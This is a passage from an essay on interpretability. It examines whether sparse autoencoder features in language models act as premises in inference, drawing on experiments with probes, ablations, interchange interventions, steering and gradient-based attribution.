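The effect on soup meets only the first requirement. An effect can also fit a feature's content and still be only an association. The word "salt" makes "pepper" more probable, but the presence of salt implies nothing about pepper. Premises differ from associations because two premises can together support a conclusion that neither supports alone. For example, if a tower is a lighthouse and it is night, the two facts together support the conclusion that the lamp is probably lit.

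A feature can be active while a model reasons without being used as a premise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that was active in step-by-step explanations, including one about borrowing in subtraction. The feature turned out to respond to particular words common in those passages, such as "eggs", "tax" and "sharing". It was also strongly active on a sentence about a computer's "robust interface", which contains no reasoning.

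### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out experimental tests for three conditions that many philosophers place on representation. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, if:

- the activations carry information about the property (information);
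- the system uses that information to perform its task (use); and
- an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong (misrepresentation).

Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

The test for information uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the model's activations. The amount of information is

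I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the property, h is the activation vector, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences shows that at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that theories of content based on information explain why probes are relevant to representation. But random networks can meet this condition too, as the probe that detected sentiment in an untrained BERT showed.

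Researchers test whether a network uses information about a property by removing some of that information from the activations and seeing whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this ablation, although it need not switch off a whole feature. The change should leave information about other properties intact, and the output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about number changes both to 50%, the model was using that information to choose the verb. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99%, its answer may be worse, but the change is evidence about tense, not number.

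Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so Harding treats successful probes as stand-ins for the ways they might do so. The ablation should reduce the information available to every plausible probe, since otherwise the later layers might still obtain it in a way the researchers missed. In practice, researchers can train several probes and check the ablation's effect on each. They also have to choose which other properties to keep constant, because they can't test for every property. If no intervention can separate two closely correlated properties, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

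The test for misrepresentation starts with an error in the model's output. In Harding's invented example, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word.

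We can apply the same test to the lighthouse feature's activation on a water tower. If reducing "lighthouse" information makes "beam" less probable and improves the prediction, this supports the view that the feature had wrongly represented the tower as a lighthouse. If the feature's content were "tall structure on the coast", the activation would have been correct, and it would be odd if making it incorrect improved the prediction. So the test gives some reason to prefer one content to the other, which the feature's triggers and effects alone did not. But that reason depends on the model's task. Harding specifies a task and a measure of success, and sets aside the dispute about what training selected for.

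Not everyone includes the third condition, that misrepresentation be possible. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires accuracy and use, and treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats the possibility of error as a test that a theory of content has to pass, not as something that helps determine what a state represents. This seems right for Harding's experiments, where the task determines which outputs are better and the correction applies that standard. But a theory still has to allow for error somewhere, because otherwise the disjunction problem returns.

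### Information for perception and use for thought

Chalmers also suggests that a state's triggers (information) and its effects (use) matter to different degrees for different kinds of content. He finds that information explains perception well. For example, a cell in the visual system represents edges at a certain angle because it responds to them. Information works less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, which don't look like anything in particular. Use helps more with these, but it often leaves several contents possible. Chalmers therefore favours a theory in which something like information is central to perception and inferential role is central to cognition.

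A language model has no clear boundary between perception and cognition. The closest thing to perception is its response to the tokens it receives, so a first-layer feature for the word "Security" might get its content mainly from the inputs that activate it. For a later feature, those inputs may be a poor guide. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that was active on landmarks in central Texas, but groups it with features for saying "Austin" because its most important effect in the prompt under study was to promote that token. Another feature promoted a seemingly unrelated set of tokens but often became active just before the name of a country's capital, so the inputs that activated it were more informative than the tokens it promoted.

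If Chalmers is right, no single rule for labelling features will work at every layer. A researcher could first label features near the input by their triggers and features near the output by their effects. The features in between are the hardest to label, and we would expect to find the steps of an inference among them.

### Swapping internal states

Finding such steps requires a hypothesis about the whole process, since a premise is a premise only in relation to a conclusion. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a process correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to explain what it takes for a network to carry out a particular computation. The central requirement is

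τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the hypothesised reasoning. An intervention i changes something in the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the reasoning. Run gives all the resulting values, and τ translates the network's activations into steps of the reasoning. The equation requires that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change to the reasoning.

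In a simplified version of their example, a network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1. The hypothesis is that it checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and answers "yes" if both checks have the same result. Two units carry the first check:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both units are zero if the first two numbers match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". For 1, 0, 1, 1, only the last pair matches, so the answer is again "no". While the network is processing the first input, a researcher replaces the values of the two units, (0, 0), with their values for the second input, (1, 0). According to the hypothesis, the network should now proceed as if neither pair matched and answer "yes". If it still answers "no", the hypothesis is wrong about these units.

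This kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, is more informative than ablation. Ablating a premise shows that the conclusion depended on it, but many other kinds of damage would also change the conclusion. After a swap, the hypothesis predicts one particular answer, which in this example neither original input would have produced.

The method can mislead if the translation is too flexible. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that records whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four numbers. No component records whether the last pair matches. But the second check can be worked out from the final answer and the first check, so a translation that combines these two values can make the circuit appear to contain the missing step. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose translation rules can lead to too many claims about what a system represents.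 A swap is therefore better evidence if the researchers identify and label the units before seeing the result.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes an inference when it completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might reach the answer in two steps, as a person might, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

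"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It uses a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the original neurons. Researchers traced which features affected which others and grouped those with similar roles by hand. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activated a group of features related to Texas. Features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups made "Austin" more probable, partly through a further group of features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also affected the "Austin" features through a path that bypassed the Texas features.

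Two groups of features can jointly support an answer that neither could single out alone, by adding to the scores of possible answers. As a simplified example, suppose the Texas features add 3 to the scores of "Austin" and "Houston", while the capital features add 3 to "Austin" and "Sacramento". "Austin" then scores 6 and the other two score 3 each. If these are the only possible answers, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives "Austin" about 91%. Without the capital features, "Austin" ties with "Houston" at about 49% each, and without the Texas features it ties with "Sacramento" at the same percentage.

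Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model, inhibiting groups of features by forcing their activations to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but left the features that promote capitals largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model continue with something other than a capital.

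For the swaps, they first ran similar prompts about other cities to find features for other places. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the new ones. The table gives the results.

| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced "Texas" | Model's new answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
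| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

Each new answer would be correct if Dallas were in the place whose features the researchers had activated. This is good evidence that the Texas features act as a premise on this prompt. A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not explain why activating features for the Byzantine Empire produces "Constantinople", or why the same "capital" features combined with five different places. The researchers had to activate the new features more strongly for some places, none of them US states. They suggest that features for these places may fit less naturally into the process the prompt had started.

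The swaps also show how we could test for sensitivity to error. Oregon has a smaller city called Dallas. If a story were set there but the Texas features became active, the model would probably answer "Austin" instead of the correct "Salem". Replacing the Texas features with Oregon features would be a correction in Harding's sense, and if the answer improved, that would be evidence that the Texas features had misrepresented the location. The original swaps made a correct answer wrong, so they show that errors in this step would affect the output, but not that the model can detect or correct them.

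Lindsey and colleagues describe several limits of their method. It gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes that reveal only a small part of what the model does. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and takes its attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model selects which tokens to move information between. The way the researchers intervene also guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so they consider the effects on the model's answers the most important evidence. They did label and group the features before measuring the effects, which reduces the risk that they chose a translation to fit the results.

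An experiment discussed by Chalmers shows why one successful inference isn't enough. Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which is a reasonable inference. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". If the edit had changed what the model represents about the tower's location, we would expect it to affect both the advice and the completion. The Dallas experiment tests only one route to a conclusion, so it leaves open what else the Texas features can support.

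### Using a content without asserting it

Even a feature that passes all these tests might work only when the model treats its content as true. Brandom holds that a more demanding grade of concept use separates the content of a concept from the act of applying it. Someone who says "if the light is red, the tram waits" uses the content "the light is red" without claiming that the light is red. The content must nevertheless be the same as in a plain assertion, because otherwise this argument would fail:

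1. If the light is red, the tram waits.
2. The light is red.
3. So the tram waits.

If "the light is red" meant one thing in the first line and something else in the second, the conclusion would not follow. Philosophers call a content used inside a larger sentence like this an embedded content. Brandom's parrot can't embed the content because it squawks only in response to red things.

A feature can carry embedded content only if its usual effects depend on the surrounding sentence. The table shows what we would expect of a feature, or group of features, for "the light is red" in a model that had learned that trams wait at red lights.

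| Use of the content | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The light is red. | The model predicts that the tram waits. |
| Negation | The light is not red. | The model doesn't predict waiting on this basis, and treats "the light is red" as false. |
| Conditional | If the light is red, the tram waits. | The model predicts waiting only if it learns that the light is red. If it learns that the tram isn't waiting, it predicts that the light isn't red. |
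| Supposition | Suppose the light is red. | The model predicts waiting while the supposition lasts, and stops when the text returns to the facts. |

The feature we are looking for would remain active in all four contexts, while other parts of the network suspended or reversed its usual effects in some of them. If a feature had the same effects in all four, it would be a detector for talk of red lights. A feature might also become active only when the text asserts that the light is red, but then something else would have to carry the content in the other contexts.

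Separate features for words wouldn't be enough, because "The light is red and not green" and "The light is green and not red" could activate the same features for "red", "green" and "not". Chalmers makes a similar point about safety, noting that features for killing and humans could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The network also needs a way to bind each "not" to the right content. Chalmers cites work by Feng and colleagues on how models track who lives where. When a model binds a name such as "Greg" to a country such as "Italy", their vectors share values in a particular part of activation space. Something similar might bind a negation to what it negates.

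Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested part of this for negation in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, which studied six open models translating between languages. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only by a negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, they calculated a direction for negation by subtracting the average activations for the positive sentences from those for the negative ones. They then added this direction to a model's activations while it read a positive sentence, or subtracted it while the model read a negative one.

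A change counted as a success only if the translation reversed the negation, was in the right language and otherwise kept the content of the sentence. In Gemma-3-4B, adding the English direction introduced a negation into 98% of English sentences, and subtracting it removed one from 88%. Random directions typically produced no successes. The English direction also worked on the other languages, though in some models it added a negation only about half the time. In the three models with available sparse autoencoders, a single feature was enough to control negation across languages, and it responded selectively to negated sentences.

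The direction seems to represent more than the word "not". In 44 cases, the models translated a negated Chinese sentence using an English word with the negation in its prefix or meaning, such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in about 68% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

This is evidence that a feature can act on part of a content while leaving the rest intact, as an embedded content requires. But translation is a weak test of inference, because a translator can preserve a negation without drawing any conclusion from it. A model could do this by copying a marker from one sentence to the other. A stronger test would be to give the model "The tower is not a lighthouse" and measure whether the lighthouse feature stays active while its effect on "beam" disappears. Adding the negation feature should then remove that effect, and subtracting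 it should restore the effect.

The experiment also doesn't cover conditionals or supposition. Researchers could test a conditional with an interchange intervention, replacing the features for "red" with those for "green" while a model processes "if the light is red, the tram waits". If the model uses the conditional as a premise, a later statement that the light is green should now lead it to predict that the tram waits, while a statement that the light is red should not.

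One result from Lindsey and colleagues offers suggestive evidence of supposition. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active as candidates for the line's last word. Inhibiting the "rabbit" features changed the ending from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The model therefore had two alternatives available and used one to choose the words leading up to it. This resembles considering a possibility before settling on it, but a candidate word isn't a claim that could be true or false. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

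### Causes and commitments

Experiments like these identify causes, and an inferentialist who follows Brandom closely can object that no pattern of causes amounts to inference:

1. An inference can be correct or incorrect.
2. A causal transition simply happens, and a complete list of a network's transitions would include its mistakes along with everything else.
3. So the standard of correctness must come from something other than the transitions.
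4. It comes from a practice in which people commit themselves to claims, ask each other for reasons, and lose their entitlement to claims they can't defend.
5. Language models, and therefore their features, are not participants in any such practice.
6. So no transition between features is an inference.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends the fifth step, arguing that only the human in a conversation with a language model can judge whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences. Researchers have found that some models can report on their internal states to a limited extent, but Fenoglio argues that an accurate report isn't yet a commitment. Making a commitment means having a position among others who can challenge a claim and impose sanctions for it. Fenoglio holds that no behavioural evidence could show that a system has this position, because having it isn't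 an ability, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it to artificial systems. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, also draws on Brandom, and focuses on assertion, commitment and accountability rather than on what a model's words refer to, since a model can refer to the right thing and still say something false about it.

The fourth step is open to doubt. If training or evolution can give a state a function, a transition can also go wrong by failing to perform its function, without anyone having made a commitment. A defender of the objection can rightly reply that a heart fails without reasoning badly, so a function alone doesn't make a failure a bad inference. But a transition might count as an inference if its function is to lead from true contents to true or probable ones. The Dallas case fits this pattern. With the Texas features active, the model reached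 the right capital, and with the California features active, it reached the answer that would have been right if Dallas were in California. Whether training gave the transition that function depends on the earlier dispute about what predicting text selects for.

The move from models to features in the fifth step also needs care. A brain cell doesn't make commitments or defend claims. If a network's features could have no part in inference because they have no position in a practice, then neither could the brain cells of a person who is giving reasons. The defender could reply that the person makes the inference and the cells only make it possible. But then the objection is about whether the whole model can infer, and its features might still have the kind of role that brain cells have in a person's thinking.

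In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's theory suits language models well because these models produce meaningful language through relations among expressions, without first matching words to things in the world. They note that Brandom explains meaning through the norms of language rather than through speakers' minds, so applying his theory to a model doesn't require deciding whether it has intentions. They point to the human ratings used in fine-tuning as the source of these norms, and propose that truth for a language model is a matter of consensus.

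This answers only part of Fenoglio's objection. Ratings give a model a standard to meet, but the raters apply it, and the model doesn't have to defend its answers or assess the raters' answers. Defining truth as consensus also brings back the problem of raters who share a mistake. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and the way language models process text. Their proposal also concerns what a model writes, so we couldn't use it to determine what the lighthouse feature means, because raters never see the feature.

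Others require only functional role, the part a state plays in a system's processing, rather than commitments. Harding reports that Piantadosi and Hill, and separately Pavlick, propose functional role as a basis for meaning in language models, and that Pavlick adds a causal theory of reference to connect the models' states with the world. Chalmers similarly allows "generalized" attitudes, which need not be the beliefs or desires of a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat might represent the temperature and have a goal. This standard requires so little that a state that meets it may still be unable to serve as a premise or keep its content when negated.

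Functional role is still the more useful standard for features. A hospital could run two identical copies of a model and give only one a recognised position in which staff could challenge its claims. On Fenoglio's criterion, only that copy might make commitments, although every feature would have the same triggers and effects in both. Like flexibility, the criterion applies to a model as a whole, so it can't distinguish a Texas feature that leads to "Austin" from a feature in the same model that leads to nothing. It may still be the right one for deciding who is responsible for what a model says.

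## What experiments show about features' triggers and effects

Some features are active on one kind of text but make a model write about something else. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on passages about competition in business and finance. When they artificially increase its activation, the model writes about war. The feature's triggers and effects together suggest that it promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war", which a label based on either alone would miss.

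Dummett's division of a word's use into circumstances and consequences therefore applies naturally to features. The division would matter little in practice if a feature's triggers and effects nearly always matched, because a label based on either would be adequate. Several research groups have measured how often the two match.

### Descriptions from triggers and from effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied about 12,000 features in four models. A language model wrote descriptions of each feature from three kinds of evidence:

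- the passages on which the feature is most active, as in ordinary automated labelling
- the tokens whose scores the feature's vector raises or lowers most, which they found by multiplying the vector by the table that turns a model's final activations into token scores
- the tokens whose scores changed most when they forced the feature up on 32 random passages

The second kind of evidence comes from the weights alone. For example, the toy lighthouse feature adds (0.8, 0.6, 0) to the residual stream for each unit of activation. If the table's entry for "beam" is (1, 1, 0) and its entry for "altar" is (0, −1, 1), each unit adds 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 to the score of "beam" and subtracts 0.6 from the score of "altar". This calculation leaves out anything later layers do with the feature.

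To test a description of the triggers, they had another model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. To test a description of the effects, they used the steering test described earlier, in which a judge has to pick the matching set of continuations out of three.

Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the first test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the second. The gaps were often large, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests. In Gemma-2, it improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

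Evidence about features' effects helped to predict their triggers as well as their effects, so the two must be related. Further evidence comes from "dead" features, which had never been active on the texts researchers had tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed new inputs from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The inputs activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. They tried about 1,600 inputs per feature, so luck may explain some of the successes.

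They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features, and for another 23% the effects were a broader version of the triggers. For 23%, as with the war feature, each description included something the other lacked. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. So a trigger label is often a fair guide to a feature's effects. But the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement may look more common than it is.

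### Features near the input and near the output

Liu and Deng compared the two sides without running any text through the model. For each feature, they calculated two lists of token scores:

l_E = w_enc W_Eᵀ

l_U = norm(w_dec) W_U

Here w_enc is the feature's encoder column and w_dec its decoder row. W_E is the table of token embeddings at the input, W_U is the table that produces token scores at the output, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before W_U. A high score in l_E means the token's embedding tends to switch the feature on. A high score in l_U means the feature makes the token more probable.

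The researchers then looked for features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as different spellings of one word. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers had a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none had a coherent group of output tokens. Coherent input groups nearly disappeared after the first third of the model. Coherent output groups became more common from layer to layer, and over half the features in the last layer had one. These results support the earlier suggestion that the best way to label a feature depends on its layer.

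In the Gemma-2 models, more features had coherent lists of both kinds in the early and late layers than in the middle layers. Gemma-2 uses the same table of token vectors for input and output, so the two lists resemble each other when a feature's encoder column and decoder row point in similar directions, as they often do in these SAEs. Some of the agreement between triggers and effects may therefore come from the model's design.

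Liu and Deng used ablation to check whether the output lists predicted real effects. They switched off features with coherent output tokens, each on the passage where it was most active, and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. In 88 to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, the change was larger than for a comparison feature of matching size. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

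Some features have effects that a list of tokens would not reveal. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, and moves more information from the tokens whose keys match the query best. A feature can change a query or a key without resembling any word. When Liu and Deng switched off features that their calculations had linked to queries, the next layer's attention changed more than when they switched off comparison features, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the test. For features linked to keys, the factor was 9 to 37.

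Such an effect is more like a change in which premises the model uses than a conclusion such as "so there is probably a lamp". An account of features' roles based only on the words they promote would leave it out.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores based on the 20 tokens its decoder row promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much artificially raising the feature's activation increases the probability of the highest-ranked of these 20 tokens when the model continues the prompt "In my experience,". They call features with high input scores input features and those with high output scores output features.

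Researchers scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, output scores tended to be high and input scores close to zero. In the layers between, both scores were low. Only a few features scored high on both.

A feature in layer 8 was most active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Raising its activation moderately had no clear effect on how the model continued "She saw a", but raising it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Activating it at the right strength made the model continue with a fluent description of a girl's messy hair.

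Arad and colleagues conclude that input features are poor tools for steering, and discarding features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold. But a feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. The "primary" feature made the model write as if the previous word had been "primary", after which "school" is a sensible next word. The output score doesn't capture this effect because it counts only the tokens that the decoder row itself promotes.

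One of the features that scored high on both had a similar effect. Its top token was "contact", but artificially increasing its activation made the model write "lenses". Both effects could be associations between words that often occur together. Still, if meaning depends on what follows from applying a concept, a step from "primary" to "school" is more relevant than one from "hair" to "hair".

Earlier work had found that features with clear descriptions might control a model poorly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Using SAEs, they found features that people could interpret in terms of the names and their order. But editing these features changed the model's answers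 less effectively than editing features they had built from labelled examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, for several steering methods and tasks, that choosing features only by how their activity correlates with a behaviour doesn't identify the best ones for steering.

### Why observation isn't enough

Even a feature's triggers can be hard to identify by observation. In an image network, a feature may be most active at one place in a picture because of something elsewhere in it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature for despair that was most active on a patch of background. They traced the activation back through the network to spilled pills and a frowning face. In one late layer, about 14 of the first 100 features were active mainly in places that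 didn't match their causes. Labels based on the most active patches would have given the wrong triggers for these features and left out their effects.

Effects are harder still to infer from observation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that records of a model's activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose a model has only two activations, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero on every text anyone has tried. Two different formulas for the output would fit all the records:

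F = x₁

G = x₁ + 5x₂

| Activations | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on a real text | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), on a real text | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1), after a push | 2 | 7 |

A push of one unit along x₂ changes the output by 0 under formula F and by 5 under formula G. G would still fit the records if we replaced the 5 with any other number, including a negative one. So we can't use a correlation, probe or any other statistic calculated from these records to determine how large the effect of the push will be, or even whether it will raise or lower the output.

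The general proof works the same way. If a push moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded activations never differ, we can add a term to the formula that is zero on every record but changes the push's effect by any amount. The proof assumes we know too little about the model to rule out such terms.

This situation was common in the data Guo and colleagues used. They compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so the activations in each group could differ in at most 10 independent directions. The activation vectors had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside those directions. A much larger set of prompts would cover more directions, so the size of the problem depends partly on how much text researchers observe.

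Observation can also mislead when two features are always active together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal on every text and the output is x₂. In the observed data, the output rises by one whenever x₁ rises by one, but changing x₁ alone has no effect on it. The two lighthouse features imagined at the start are an example, since they were active on the same passages but only one had any effect.

Researchers can avoid the problem because they have the model's weights as well as its records. They can use the weights to calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. The gradient is (1, 0) for F and (1, 5) for G. To predict the effect of a small push, they multiply each part of the push by the matching part of the gradient and add the results. For the push (0, 1), the predicted effect is 0 for F and 5 for G.

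Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked features with a method that uses only observed activity. Switching off the top-ranked feature altered the activations four times as much as switching off the 23rd, but hardly changed the probability. Switching off the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

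The main comparison covered four models. The researchers switched off one feature at a time and recorded whether the correct answer became more or less probable. Gradients predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. Linear probes, which fit a straight line to the relation between a feature's activity and the output, were right in only 17 to 35%. This is worse than random guessing, partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as an error. The probes used only the last token of a prompt, so they predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

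In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) found a similar division in ten models and 15 tasks. They built features for concepts chosen in advance, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Features built from activations were best at detecting a concept, and features built from gradients were best at changing the output. With the simpler of their two methods, using gradients instead of activations roughly doubled the effect of an intervention on the same activations.

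Timing may explain part of the difference. The activations for "he" and "she" differ only after the model has read the word, while an intervention has to act before the model predicts it. When Drechsel and Herbold chose SAE features using activations from before the word, the average effect on the word's probability rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the effect of gradient-based features. The best feature for detecting lighthouses may therefore not be the best for making a model write about them, and a researcher who gives both the same label could be describing two different things.

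### Information that is present but unused

The same gap has a longer history in research on probes, which can recover information from a model's activations whether or not the model uses it. Guo and colleagues credit Hewitt and Liang (2019) with separating what activations encode from what the probe itself learns, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) with separating what activations encode from what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model answered wrongly, a probe recovered the right answer in about 74% of cases, which the paper interprets as information "present but not used". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) finds that a probe could identify speakers from the top layers of a speech-recognition model, although speaker identity accounted for very little of those layers' activity.

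If a probe finds the right answer when the model gets it wrong, that doesn't prove the model ignored the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the right answer Z is either 0 or 1, and a model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is −2 or −1. The model always chooses answer 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1, even though a probe could be right every time. The information did affect the model's scores, but not enough to change its answer.

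Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured how an internal state's effects develop during training. They gave Pythia models lists that matched names with tasks, then asked for one person's task. When a model answered wrongly, they pushed its activations from the wrong answer towards the right one, along a direction derived from a probe. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, this corrected 9 of 324 errors at training step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000, and 241 of 271 at the end of training.

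Training may have given these directions an effect on the output that they had lacked. But the researchers trained a new probe for each checkpoint, sometimes on a different layer, so the directions from the early probes may just have been worse. If training did give the directions their effect, it changed what a state caused as well as what triggered it, and a learning period in Dretske's sense would have to cover both.

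### One feature in many contexts

So far, we have treated each feature as if it had one set of effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same feature in many different contexts. Each removal changes the scores of all the tokens, which gives a list of changes that can be compared with the lists from other contexts. Their simplest measure is the average cosine similarity between every pair of these lists:

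C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠k} cos(Δ_i, Δ_k)

Here Δ_i is the list of changes in context i, and n is the number of contexts. If removing a feature always lowers the score of "France" and does nothing else, C is 1. If removing it lowers only "apple" in one context and only "car" in another, the cosine similarity for that pair of contexts is 0.

Some researchers distinguish two kinds of feature, borrowing terms from programming. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, while a pointer-like feature is tied to an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying an earlier word.

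To find pointer-like features, the researchers used tasks that the model could solve only by using the prompt. In one, a sequence of random words appeared twice, and the model had to give the word that had followed it the first time. In another, the prompt stated that "every storpist is a stopin", and the model had to apply this rule to a new character. In a translation task, the model had to combine the prompt's instructions with what it had learned about words. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly. For value-like features, they selected those that let them change the country a model assigned to a city without changing other facts about the city.

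The selected pointer-like features affected the model's answers. In a task that required matching groups of words with labels given in the prompt, removing nine of these features at once lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The difference was much smaller in some other cases. With one kind of SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after removing five copying features and 98.3% after removing the comparison features.

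Individual features rarely had one consistent effect. Of the 239 pointer-like features, counted separately for each task and kind of SAE, only three changed the scores in nearly the same direction every time. Another three had effects that varied within a few directions, and the rest had no simple pattern. Of about 10,600 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had effects in a single consistent direction, but between 14% and 36%, depending on the kind of SAE, showed some simpler pattern, usually involving several directions. All these results come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the number of features in each category depends on the thresholds the researchers chose.

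These results count against the idea that a feature's inferential role is a fixed list of words it makes more probable, because hardly any of these features would then have a role. What follows from a premise depends on the other premises, so a feature that made the same word more probable in every context would behave less like a premise. In the Dallas experiment, the Texas features led to "Austin" when the features for "capital" were active. In a question about the state's largest city, we would expect them to support "Houston" instead.

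A feature's role might therefore be a rule that relates contexts to effects. The rule for a copying feature could be to raise the score of whatever word followed the current sequence earlier in the text. Its effects would vary with the context while the rule stayed the same, much as "tomorrow" refers to a different date every day but always means the day after today.

A complicated enough rule can fit any set of effects, even a random one. To show that a feature follows a rule, researchers would have to state the rule first and then use it to predict the feature's effects in new contexts. For instance, if "lamp" came after a sequence's first occurrence, removing the copying feature at the end of the second occurrence should lower the probability of "lamp" more than that of other words. Hoang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with such a rule for copying features but don't test it.

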